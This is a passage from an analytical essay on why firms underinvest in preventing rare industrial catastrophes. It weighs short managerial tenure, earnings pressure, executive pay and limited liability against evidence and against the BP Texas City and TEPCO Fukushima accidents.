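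If four managers in a row maintain the plant properly at first but skip maintenance in their last three years, the yearly chance of an accident rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 450. An investigator could test for this pattern at a refinery where managers changed often, such as Texas City, by checking whether maintenance spending fell toward the end of each manager's stay.

### Loan officers who moved on

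Guttentag and Herring made an early version of this argument about banks in 1986. They wrote that the gap between a decision-maker's exposure to a shock and the firm's exposure grows as shocks become rarer and as people change jobs more often. A consultant had told them that most large American banks tied incentive pay to annual performance. A loan officer who lent more in a given year therefore earned more that year, and would probably have a different job, perhaps at another bank, before the borrower got into trouble.

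Even if managers never changed jobs, they would have less incentive to prevent rare catastrophes than frequent minor accidents. A bonus based on profit reflects the full cost of a plant's minor injuries each year, but if a catastrophe costs the firm $10 billion, the most it can take from the manager is a bonus and a job. This limit on the manager's losses, like the owners' limited liability, weakens the incentive to prevent very large losses in particular.

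Guttentag and Herring also thought these incentives could prolong disaster myopia, because a loan officer has no reason to look for information about a loss that someone else will face. But they pointed out that loan officers could have dominated a bank's policy only if senior managers also believed the risks were avoidable. The same objection applies to a plant manager, whom head office can overrule. A plant manager's short tenure fully explains underinvestment in safety only if the manager's superiors also have short horizons or don't know what the manager is neglecting.

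John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that managers often have short horizons. In a passage that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) quotes, he says that managers hold their positions for only a few years and that corporate strategy has to satisfy investors and quarterly earnings reports. This makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

### Injuries and quarterly earnings

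The effect of earnings reports is easier to test than the effect of tenure. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at firms that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts with rates at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. Firms that barely reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study of injury reports that American workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from 2002 to 2011. The data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces. Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher at firms under the most pressure to meet earnings forecasts. The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than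 two cents a share, and 3.69 at the others.

The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending and higher output per employee, which suggests that firms were saving on things like training and making people work faster or longer. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so discretionary spending is an indirect measure of it. The difference was smaller in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts. Caskey and Ozel suggest in their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), that managers in these settings find it harder to overlook what injuries cost.

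This is fairly good evidence for the first premise, that pressure for results now can come at the expense of safety, but it isn't evidence about tenure. An executive who expects to stay for 20 years may be just as afraid of missing a forecast, because a miss can make the share price fall sharply and, as Ozel notes in Magelssen's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017), can affect a chief executive's career. The firms in the pressured group may also differ from the others in some way the researchers did not measure.

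The study also covers only everyday injuries and leaves out regulated companies. A later study, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that firms released 15 percent more toxic substances when they met or just beat forecasts. Toxic releases are somewhat closer to process safety than everyday injuries are, although a plant can release more toxic waste without having an accident.

Taking a company private doesn't reliably make it safer. UCLA Anderson Review reports that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, perhaps because the buyers wanted a clean record when they sold the companies. But *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) cites other research which found that private companies had worse safety and that coverage by stock analysts improved safety.

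### Stock options, spills and recalls

Much of the research on executives looks at how firms pay them. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share price rises above that price but gets nothing if it stays below, however far it falls. An executive who owns shares therefore loses money in a disaster, while one who holds only options may lose little if the share price was already below the fixed price.

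Minor (2016), in *Executive Compensation and Misconduct*, examined violations of environmental law by about 1,500 of the largest American public companies from 1996 to 2006. He compared each firm's record across years in which options made up different shares of the chief executive's equity pay. The odds of a violation in the following year were 42 to 65 percent higher when that pay was all options than when it was all stock. On the lower estimate, the chance of a violation rose from about 15 percent to 20 percent. The odds of a violation with a fine in the top quarter almost tripled, but there was no clear link for violations with fines in the bottom quarter.

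Few of these events were disasters, since the average fine was about $223,000. BP's 2006 oil spill at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, came closer. Minor attributes it mainly to poorly maintained pipes. BP's chief executive had given about 250 top managers annual contracts based on their divisions' short-run profits. Prosecutors estimated that lax safety standards had saved the company $9.6 million, and the spill cost it at least $605 million. The case fits the deferred-maintenance example well, but Minor chose it because the pipes did leak.

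Studies of other harms have found similar results. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) found more product safety problems at companies that paid their chief executives heavily in options. The University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct* describes a similar link with violations of health and safety rules. According to HR Grapevine (2025), these violations became less common after a 2005 accounting rule discouraged firms from granting options by requiring them to count share-based pay as an expense.

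That rule is a useful test because it affected options for everyone and individual firms didn't choose it. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* uses the same rule to argue that options for ordinary employees reduce injuries by encouraging people to stay and cooperate. If both findings are right, the rule had opposing effects on workplace safety. Options can also make executives cautious. Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes research suggesting that executives whose options have gained a lot of value become preoccupied with protecting those gains.

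This is evidence that executives respond to what they personally stand to lose. But options change how much of a loss an executive bears, while the argument about tenure is about when the loss occurs.

### Years served and years left

The few results on tenure don't clearly support the argument that a manager's short tenure reduces spending on safety. Wowak and his colleagues followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Gilroy (2015) reports that the link between stock options and product recalls was strongest for executives who were new to the job. It was weaker for long-serving executives and almost absent for founders, which may matter for AI developers still run by their founders.

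This doesn't support the argument that executives neglect safety most when they are about to leave, because a new chief executive usually has more years left than one who has served for 15. The researchers' explanation is that executives grow more conservative over time, which has nothing to do with who will be in charge when an accident happens.

Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, also found fewer accidents at firms with longer-serving chief executives. They were studying overconfidence and included tenure only as a control. The link nearly disappeared when they counted accidents per employee. Firms with older chief executives, who are presumably closer to retirement, had more accidents, as the argument predicts, but this link was not statistically significant either when measured per employee.

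Al-Najjar and Abualqumboz (2023), in *Do CEO career dynamics matter in environmental management?*, tested how tenure and career horizon relate to environmental management in British companies, but did not test their effect on accidents. None of these studies isolates the effect of tenure on major accidents. Nearly all of them concern chief executives, but a plant manager several levels below may be the one who decides whether to inspect a pipe.

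A better test would look at managers whose departure dates were fixed in advance, by a compulsory retirement age or a regular rotation, and check whether maintenance spending falls in their last year or two at the plant. Fixed dates matter because firms also replace managers for running a plant badly, and in those cases the neglect may have caused the short tenure.

Longer tenure could also make a plant less safe. Management researchers often treat long tenure as a sign of rigidity and attachment to the status quo, according to *Manager Characteristics and SMEs' Restructuring Decisions* (2024). Someone who has run a plant with a broken alarm for ten years may have got used to it, and may not want to admit that it should have been fixed in the first year. A newcomer can ask about it without embarrassment and blame the predecessor for the repair bill. But long-serving managers know the plant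 better and may remember its last serious accident. Because the net effect is uncertain, it seems safer to extend the period for which managers face consequences than to keep them in the same job.

### Consequences that follow the manager

If investors could see that a plant was skipping maintenance, the company's share price would fall at once, and a manager who owned shares could lose money before leaving. But Minor argues that investors have difficulty identifying choices such as skipping pipe inspections, so the price may not fall until a pipe leaks.

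Firms also dismiss people after disasters. BP ousted its chief executive, Tony Hayward, a few months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, according to HR Reporter's *New research says CEOs have a vital — but indirect — influence*. Suppose dismissal would cost our plant manager $10 million, and the manager's bonus is 0.1 percent of the plant's profit, with each cost deducted when the plant pays it. Halving the risk for five years lowers the chance of dismissal by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 to the manager. The manager would therefore gain by buying the $3 million measure, which would reduce bonuses by $15,000 over that time, but lose by buying the $60 million system, which would reduce them by $60,000. The threat of dismissal can make managers care about accidents during their tenure, but not about those that happen afterward.

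Deferred pay can cover a longer period. In *CEO Inside Debt and Employee Workplace Safety*, Wu, Li and Yu (2022) studied pensions and other money that a company owes its chief executive, who may lose it if the company fails. Companies that owed their chief executives more had fewer injuries, and there was some evidence that this was because they invested more in safety. The deferred pay would have to stay at risk for at least seven years after a manager leaves to make the $60 million system attractive to someone who stays for five years. Three years would be enough to make maintenance attractive in the manager's last year.

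A clawback, which takes back pay the manager has already received, would need to last just as long. It is also hard to apply fairly, because if an accident happened ten years and two managers later, the firm would have to work out whose neglect caused it. Penalizing every former manager would avoid that problem, but managers would then lose pay for their successors' mistakes. Longer horizons may have other drawbacks. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) cites a proposal to make pay depend on performance after a chief executive leaves. In the paper's own simulation, however, firms performed better when the chief executive's horizon was short, because it then matched that of the department heads. The simulation is about pay and performance, so it provides little evidence about rare accidents.

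The best evidence that personal exposure matters comes from a 2009 Delaware Supreme Court ruling that executives who don't sit on the board owe shareholders the same duties of loyalty and care as directors do, which made it easier to sue them. Shen and colleagues found that over the next two years, injury rates at workplaces of firms incorporated in Delaware fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to similar workplaces of firms incorporated elsewhere. The fall was larger at firms where no executive responsible for managing risk sat on the board, as one would expect if the ruling caused it. These were again everyday injuries, and the study doesn't show whether executives also worried about accidents that might happen after they left.

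Minor's theoretical objection to penalties on executives is that a firm can offset all but very severe ones by paying the executive more in options, which restores the level of risk the firm originally wanted. Owners who also gain from the risk might do this, but owners who would bear the full cost of an accident and were unhappy with their managers' neglect would not.

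## How does limited liability weaken a firm's reason to prevent catastrophe?

Owners may be content to let managers take risks if someone else will bear part of the loss. The owners of the plant with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion accident may stand to lose only $2 billion. They then have less reason to make it safe, even if everyone involved knows the odds and expects to stay for 30 years.

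### Owners, caps and empty pockets

Limited liability protects owners, who can lose the value of their shares but not their other assets. It also protects a parent company that owns a plant through a subsidiary, which is a very common arrangement. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, cite a count of more than 200,000 subsidiaries belonging to 17,731 listed firms in 52 countries.

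A statutory cap protects the firm itself by limiting what it must pay for certain harms, however rich it is. A judgment-proof firm, by contrast, doesn't have enough money to pay what it owes. The asbestos maker Manville faced more than 16,500 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982. *Limited liability and investment* (Hou, 2021) reports that none of its shareholders was personally liable and that the fund for victims was paying only 5.1 percent of claims.

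Each limit needs its own remedy. Repealing a liability cap achieves nothing if the firm has no money beyond the capped amount, and making shareholders personally liable helps only if they are rich enough to pay. Japan puts no cap on a nuclear operator's liability, but the Fukushima accident cost more than TEPCO, the plant's owner, could pay by itself.

Firms can also deliberately limit the assets that accident victims could claim. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe New York taxi owners whose operating licenses were worth about $275,000 each. Many borrowed against the licenses, so the lender would be paid before any injured pedestrian. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three licenses each. It is unclear how common such tactics are among industrial firms. One study that Che and Spier cite attributed a 20 percent rise in the number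 of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large firms handing risky work to smaller ones. Another found that oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of the work in-house.

### How much a firm with too little to lose will spend

The efficient level of care minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of prevention plus the expected harm. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but whose assets y are smaller than the harm L, minimizes x + p(x)y instead. It stops spending on care where −p′(x)y = 1, even though another dollar would reduce expected harm by L/y dollars. If the firm has $2 billion in assets and an accident would cause $10 billion in harm, that dollar would reduce expected harm by $5.

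The result also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell assumes courts set at the efficient level. For this plant, due care means buying the first $3 million measure but not the second.

| Yearly spending on prevention | Total cost to society | Firm with $5 billion, strict liability | Firm with $5 billion, negligence | Firm with $2 billion, strict liability | Firm with $2 billion, negligence |
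|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $3 million | $8 million | $5.5 million | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| $6 million | $8.5 million | $7.25 million | $6 million | $6.5 million | $6 million |

The first measure halves the risk, so under strict liability it is worth buying only for a firm with at least $6 billion to lose. Under negligence, a firm that buys the measure is no longer liable at all. It saves its whole expected loss, so the measure is worth buying for a firm with at least $3 billion to lose. The firm with $5 billion would therefore buy the measure only under negligence, and the firm with $2 billion would not buy it under either rule.

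This advantage of a negligence rule depends on what a court can find out. A court can check whether a plant had a blast wall, but it may struggle to determine how well the plant trained its operators. If courts wrongly blamed a careful firm half the time, the firm would need $4 billion at stake, instead of $3 billion, before it bought the measure.

Firms with few assets also take on too many dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, owners with $2 billion at stake would run the chemical plant for a profit of $5 million a year before accident losses, although it causes $10 million of expected harm. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, even for rich firms. A firm that buys the $3 million measure isn't liable for the remaining $5 million a year of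 expected harm, so it would run a plant that costs society more than it produces.

Che and Spier note that limited liability can also lead a firm close to bankruptcy to take too much care, because victims cannot later collect the money it spends on precautions. This effect is small for rare accidents. With a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident, it makes the $3 million measure only about $1,500 cheaper for the firm.

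### Why such firms buy too little insurance

Insurance could make a firm take the whole loss into account, but a firm whose assets are much smaller than that loss has little reason to buy it. Without the measure, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the full $10 billion loss at the plant. An uninsured firm with $2 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $2 million a year, so four-fifths of the premium would cover harm that would otherwise fall on other people.

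In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit never buys this insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm. A risk-averse firm buys it under strict liability only if its assets exceed a certain level. Under negligence, no firm buys it, because taking due care is a cheaper way to avoid paying.

Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set the premium to match. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the $3 million measure is working, the premium stays the same whether or not the firm buys it, so the firm has no reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could then make some plants more dangerous. A firm with $7 billion in assets and no insurance would buy the measure under strict liability to protect its own money, but might drop it once fully insured.

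Shavell expects insurers to do better with safety devices than with operator training, which is harder to observe. A regulator could instead require the measure directly, if it knows enough to choose the right one. Firms would still not pay for the remaining accidents, so they could still run plants that do more harm than good.

### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

Judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay for all the harm they cause, were common in Texas oil and gas drilling. Four-fifths of producers had annual revenue of about $1 million or less, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000 each. Plugging a well at the end of its life typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A company that goes bankrupt before plugging its wells can leave the state to pay for the work.

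In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all drillers to post bonds or buy similar insurance. Insurers based their prices on a firm's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected the industry. The requirement took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so he could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

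Among firms producing since before 1997, 28 percent of the smallest fifth exited in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth barely changed, at about 7 percent. The smaller firms also cut production by about 5 percent on average as they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Environmental performance improved mainly among small firms, as the theory predicts. Firms leaving the industry had been abandoning about 0.08 unplugged wells for every lease they operated, and this fell to about 0.025. Violations of water-protection rules, weighted by the number of leases, fell by a third among the smallest 80 percent of firms but didn't change meaningfully among large drillers. Part of the improvement came from firms with the worst records leaving the industry, rather than from the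 remaining firms becoming more careful.

Boomhower also found that blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by about 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent when he used Louisiana as a comparison. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true fall could have been as small as about 5 percent. He couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so it is unclear whether small drillers were responsible for the fall. He also measured the change from the passage of the law, nine months before any firm had to comply. Firms may have prepared early, but the timing makes it harder to credit the bonds with the whole improvement.

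The law did not end the problem of abandoned wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* finds that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after they change hands. The Texas Tribune's *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (2025) reported that at least eight abandoned wells in West Texas had blown out since late 2024.

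### Parents and subsidiaries after Bestfoods

A large company can limit its potential losses by holding its dangerous plants in subsidiaries. Under the American Superfund law, companies responsible for toxic sites must pay to clean them up, which costs an average of $43 million for a site on the National Priorities List. If a subsidiary can't pay, the government may try to collect from its parent.

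Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others required proof that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form in this way or operated the polluting facility itself. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection where courts had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

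Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of states from 1994 to 2003, using the toxic emissions that plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They controlled for changes at each parent company and in the use of each chemical. In the five years after the ruling, subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other subsidiaries. Plants without a parent company showed no such increase, which makes a regional explanation such as a local boom unlikely. Emissions into air and water, which were not the focus of Superfund enforcement, did not change significantly.

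The subsidiaries became at least 15 percent less likely to reduce pollution by improving their equipment or production processes. Higher production does not explain their increased pollution, since output and employment hardly changed. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and in public companies that were closer to financial distress or already had cleanup obligations. They were also stronger where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, which fits the evidence on stock options. The comparisons between these smaller groups are less reliable, because the plants that gained protection and those that did not also differed in other ways.

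### From pollution to disasters

These studies provide good evidence that firms spend less on preventing harm when they can leave others to pay for the damage. It is harder to say how much less they would spend on preventing a rare disaster.

A company that buries toxic waste knows it is doing so and can expect that it may eventually have to pay. A manager who thinks an explosion is impossible won't respond to a change in who would pay for it. Limited liability could therefore affect explosion prevention less than it affects pollution. It can also make managers more likely to neglect rare events by drawing their attention elsewhere.

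But many subsidiaries could afford a $43 million cleanup, while a $10 billion explosion would bankrupt nearly all of them. If managers take the risk of an explosion seriously, the parent's protection from liability should matter much more to their decision than it would for a cleanup. The net effect could be in either direction.

Blowouts are the closest to a disaster of the accidents in either study, but they were not very rare. Before the Texas law, a rig that worked all year had roughly a 1-in-10 chance of one, about 100 times the plant's yearly chance of a catastrophe. Most blowouts also do far less damage than a refinery explosion. A drop in blowouts suggests that making firms pay can improve process safety, but it doesn't show that the same policy would work for accidents so rare that no manager at the firm has seen one.

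### What BP paid after Deepwater Horizon

When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic damages from an oil spill at $75 million. The operator also had to pay the full cost of the cleanup. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and within two months it agreed to a $20 billion fund for claims. In 2018 BP put the total cost of the accident at about $65 billion before tax, more than 800 times the cap, although that total includes cleanup costs and fines, which the cap did not cover. BP survived, although its share price more than halved in the first few months and it sold many of its assets.

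The cap did not apply to gross negligence or to violations of federal safety rules, and in 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. A subsidiary held the lease on the well, so BP could perhaps have tried to leave the subsidiary to pay. It had good reason not to, because it wanted to keep drilling in the United States and needed the government's permission. A small company with a single well would have had much less to lose.

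BP was worth roughly $180 billion before the explosion, far more than the accident cost it. Under Shavell's model, it should therefore have bought every safety measure that cost less than the expected harm it avoided. If it did not, limited liability is a poor explanation. More likely, its managers misjudged the risk, had got used to warning signs, or stood to lose too little personally.

A firm's behavior before an accident depends on what it expects to pay if one happens, and BP's managers had little reason to expect the cap to protect them. The cap did not cover cleanup costs, and Exxon had paid more than $3 billion after one of its tankers, the *Exxon Valdez*, ran aground in 1989.

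BP's experience shows that limited liability may matter little at a large, solvent firm whose worst plausible accident would cost less than the firm is worth. But an accident three times as expensive would have cost more than BP's market value, so even BP was judgment-proof for an accident of that size.

### The case for limited liability

Limited liability also makes it easier to raise money for large projects. If shareholders had to pay all of a company's debts, someone who bought a few shares could lose their house because of a decision made in another country. Investors would have to watch managers closely, and owning shares in many companies would be risky. According to Hou, if victims could collect the whole sum from any shareholder, each investor would also need to know how rich the others were, since the richest would probably end up paying.

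Some legal scholars would instead make each shareholder pay only in proportion to their holding. Critics reply that victims would have to collect small sums from hundreds of thousands of people, many of them abroad. The case for protecting parent companies from liability is weaker, because a parent already watches its subsidiaries and has the money to do so. Akey and Appel cite this as a reason courts are more willing to hold parents liable than individual shareholders.

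Hou argues that full liability can prevent worthwhile investment when much of a project's benefit goes to other people. Suppose the plant produces benefits worth $12 million a year, of which the firm keeps $6 million and its customers and workers get the rest. With full liability, the firm's cheapest way to run the plant is to buy the safety measure and bear $8 million a year in prevention and expected harm. That is more than the firm would keep, so it won't open the plant. If its owners can lose only $2 billion, they will open it without the measure. Society then gains $2 million a year, compared with nothing if the plant doesn't open and $4 million if it opens with the measure.

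The same protection can also lead a firm to open a plant that costs society more than it provides. If the total benefit were only $9 million and the firm still kept $6 million, the owners would still open the plant, and society would lose $1 million a year. Hou accepts that limited liability is an imprecise tool for this reason. In the model, the argument for it also weakens as competition increases, because firms with full liability then come closer to the best result for society. The paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't test the model on data.

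Texas offers some evidence of how much investment is lost when firms have to cover more of the harm they cause. The bonds drove out many small drillers, but most of their production moved to larger firms, and Boomhower suggests that some of the lost production may not have been worth its social cost. Bonds can also exclude useful firms, because insurers have to charge for assessing each one. But a government that wants more of an activity than firms would choose under full liability could subsidize it directly and still make them pay for their accidents.

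## Which explanations fit Texas City and Fukushima?

All five explanations predict that a firm will spend too little on prevention, so evidence of underspending doesn't help to choose between them. But each also predicts something more specific about what an investigator would find.

| Explanation | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of feedback | Managers could not see whether prevention was working | Managers received measurements of the hazard and did not act on them |
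| Disaster myopia | After a long quiet period, managers lowered their estimate of the risk or stopped thinking about it | Managers expected a disaster, or had seen one recently |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff noticed departures from the firm's own standards, accepted them and then accepted more | Few warning signs, or prompt repairs |
| Short managerial tenure | Managers put off spending that would pay off after they left | The people who cut spending stayed for years |
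| Limited liability | Managers knew the risk and expected other people to bear much of the loss | The firm could pay for the accident and expected to |

Many facts fit more than one explanation, and deferred maintenance fits all five. If nobody analyzed a hazard, managers may have thought the accident impossible, expected to leave before it happened, or expected to avoid paying for most of the damage.

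How managers responded to warnings is more informative. We would expect those who had merely underestimated the danger to at least order a proper study, and those with poor incentives to believe the warning but do little. But this test can mislead too, because a manager who doesn't want to pay for prevention has a reason to doubt the warning.

### What BP knew about Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at the Texas City refinery were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board. The main gauge measured the level in only the bottom nine feet. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet.

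The tower overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel that received emergency discharges and vented them to the open air through a stack. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around trailers, the nearest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

BP took over the Texas City refinery after merging with the oil company Amoco in 1999. Maintenance spending there fell by 41 percent during the 1990s, and after the merger BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25 percent. The head of another refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

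In 2002 a new site director found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a possible "major site incident." Its findings went to executives in London. A follow-up review blamed the refinery's condition on the fall in maintenance spending.

BP responded mostly by repairing infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks rather than the process units. Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, as expected in Repenning and Sterman's capability trap. In late 2004, refining executives issued a "challenge" to cut the 2005 budget by another 25 percent, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*.

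Disaster myopia is a poor explanation for Texas City, because the refinery had not gone long without a serious accident. A fire in March 2004 caused $30 million in damage, and that September two workers died after hot water and steam burned them. In November the site's leaders showed supervisors photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974, along with a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work."

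These managers did misjudge the danger in another way. They expected deaths but blamed them largely on workers who broke safety rules, so their plans focused on enforcing the rules. Executives in London may also have underestimated the risk. BP's chief executive received a report on 2004 that praised safety improvements across the refining business but didn't mention Texas City's three major accidents that year. But BP's head of refining and marketing had attended a presentation about the fatal ones in October.

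A lack of feedback doesn't explain the neglect either. The refinery counted its leaks and other losses of containment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In August 2004 its process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City had accounted for 45 percent of BP's process safety losses in refining over five years. He also warned that process safety accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare.

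Managers had the information, but their pay gave them little reason to use it. In 2003 and 2004, cost targets determined 50 percent of the refinery's bonus, while safety, measured only by the injury rate, determined 10 percent. BP had removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula in 2003. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the process safety manager linked the fall to that change. This evidence comes from one plant at a time when much else was changing, but it suggests that better measurements would have achieved little unless someone's pay or promotion depended on them.

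### The drum that nobody replaced

The history of the blowdown drum is the best evidence of normalization of deviance at Texas City. An Amoco safety standard first issued in 1977 banned new drums that vented to the air and required refineries to replace old ones when they made major changes to the equipment. In 1997 Amoco replaced this drum with a similar one anyway.

The unit had eight serious releases from its blowdown system between 1994 and 2004, and six of them formed vapor clouds at or near ground level. In one, staff overfilled a different tower for hours because of a faulty level reading, much as they would in 2005, but the vapor did not ignite. The CSB says in its summary that nobody investigated these releases, but says in a later chapter that the company investigated three. Liquid levels had also been high during most startups of the tower that overflowed in 2005. The refinery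 had never set an upper limit for that level, so its monitoring system didn't record these startups as a problem.

People at the refinery had clearly got used to warning signs, but they had not produced measurements and waivers as NASA did before the *Challenger* accident. The CSB found no evidence that the refinery had ever asked for permission to depart from the company's engineering specifications for the drum. BP managers said afterward that the standard did not apply to the 1997 work because it was a "replacement in kind". The standard contained no exemption for such replacements, and the CSB found no record that anyone had relied on one at the time.

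Without that paperwork, it is hard to tell whether managers thought the drum was safe or did not want to pay for a new system. Some evidence suggests they did not want to pay. In 2002 engineers were designing a pipe to carry gas from a new unit to a flare, which burns it off safely. They asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve the older unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings".

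The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of it represents an expected loss of about $150,000. Connecting the unit to a flare would have cost more than the larger pipe alone, but the risk was probably much higher than 1 in 10,000, given six vapor clouds in about a decade. The CSB judged that a flare would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

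Normalization seems to explain the operators' behavior better than the manager's decisions. The operators had seen the tower run too full many times without harm, and they were used to working around written procedures that didn't match how the unit ran. Saving money explains their behavior less well, because they had no budget to protect.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, found that staff tolerated serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries. That supports the view that the problem was company-wide, but it also makes this tolerance a poor predictor of which refinery would explode. Texas City stood out more clearly for its equipment, which in 2004 ranked 79th among 82 American refineries for the share of time it was available to run. That ranking and the refinery's share of BP's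 losses were both available before the explosion, so hindsight could not have influenced them.

### On someone else's watch

Late in 2004 the Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City about safety and interviewed 112. The consultants said they had never seen so many changes of leadership and organization in such a short time. They reported that managers paid close attention to injuries because injuries counted against them personally. Avoiding the cost of maintaining equipment was more acceptable "because the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch."

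That is almost exactly what the argument about short tenure predicts, and the consultants delivered their report two months before the explosion. But the report records what people at the refinery thought was happening, and the CSB did not compare spending in managers' first and last years.

The most senior people involved do not fit the short-tenure argument. John Browne, the chief executive who ordered the 25 percent cut in 1999, was still running BP in 2005. The site director who found the equipment in decline in 2002 was still in charge of the refinery when it exploded. His case also shows that a change of manager can help, since soon after he arrived he ordered the study that found the decline. Short tenure may explain why managers lower down went along with the cuts, but it doesn't explain why head office wanted them.

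Limited liability explains even less. BP could easily afford an accident of this size, and it later afforded the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill. The loss exceeded the refinery's profit in 2004, its best year ever. If BP spent too little on prevention, it spent less than was in its own shareholders' interest.

BP agreed that the accident was preventable but disputed the CSB's emphasis on money. A spokesman said BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The CSB has the stronger case because an internal BP review had already blamed spending cuts for the refinery's condition in 2002. In July 2004, the site's leaders also told BP's head of refining and marketing that they preferred to rely on staff and procedures rather than buy new hardware, and acknowledged that this left a "shrinking margin for human error."

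### TEPCO's calculation

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Acton and Hibbs (2012), in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, report that the station's license was based on a tsunami of at most 3.1 meters, the height of one that reached the coast after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO built the main buildings 10 meters above sea level and the seawater cooling pumps at about 4 meters. In 2002 it voluntarily raised the assumed tsunami height to 5.7 meters, but its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed the analysis nor updated the license.

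In 2008 TEPCO simulated a repeat of the earthquake that struck the region in the year 869. The preliminary results suggested that a tsunami could run up the slope to more than 15 meters above sea level. TEPCO later said it had doubted the simulations and had intended to pursue them with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. It appears not to have done so, and it did not report the results to NISA until March 7, 2011.

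Four days later a tsunami flooded much of the site to a height of 14 to 15 meters. Eleven of the 12 emergency diesel generators in service failed. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling over the next three days, and their fuel melted.

TEPCO could not have learned from operating the plant that its tsunami defenses were too low. Geologists had found that massive tsunamis hit the region about once every 1,000 years, so 40 years without one was unsurprising. The explanation that firms lack feedback therefore fits Fukushima much better than Texas City.

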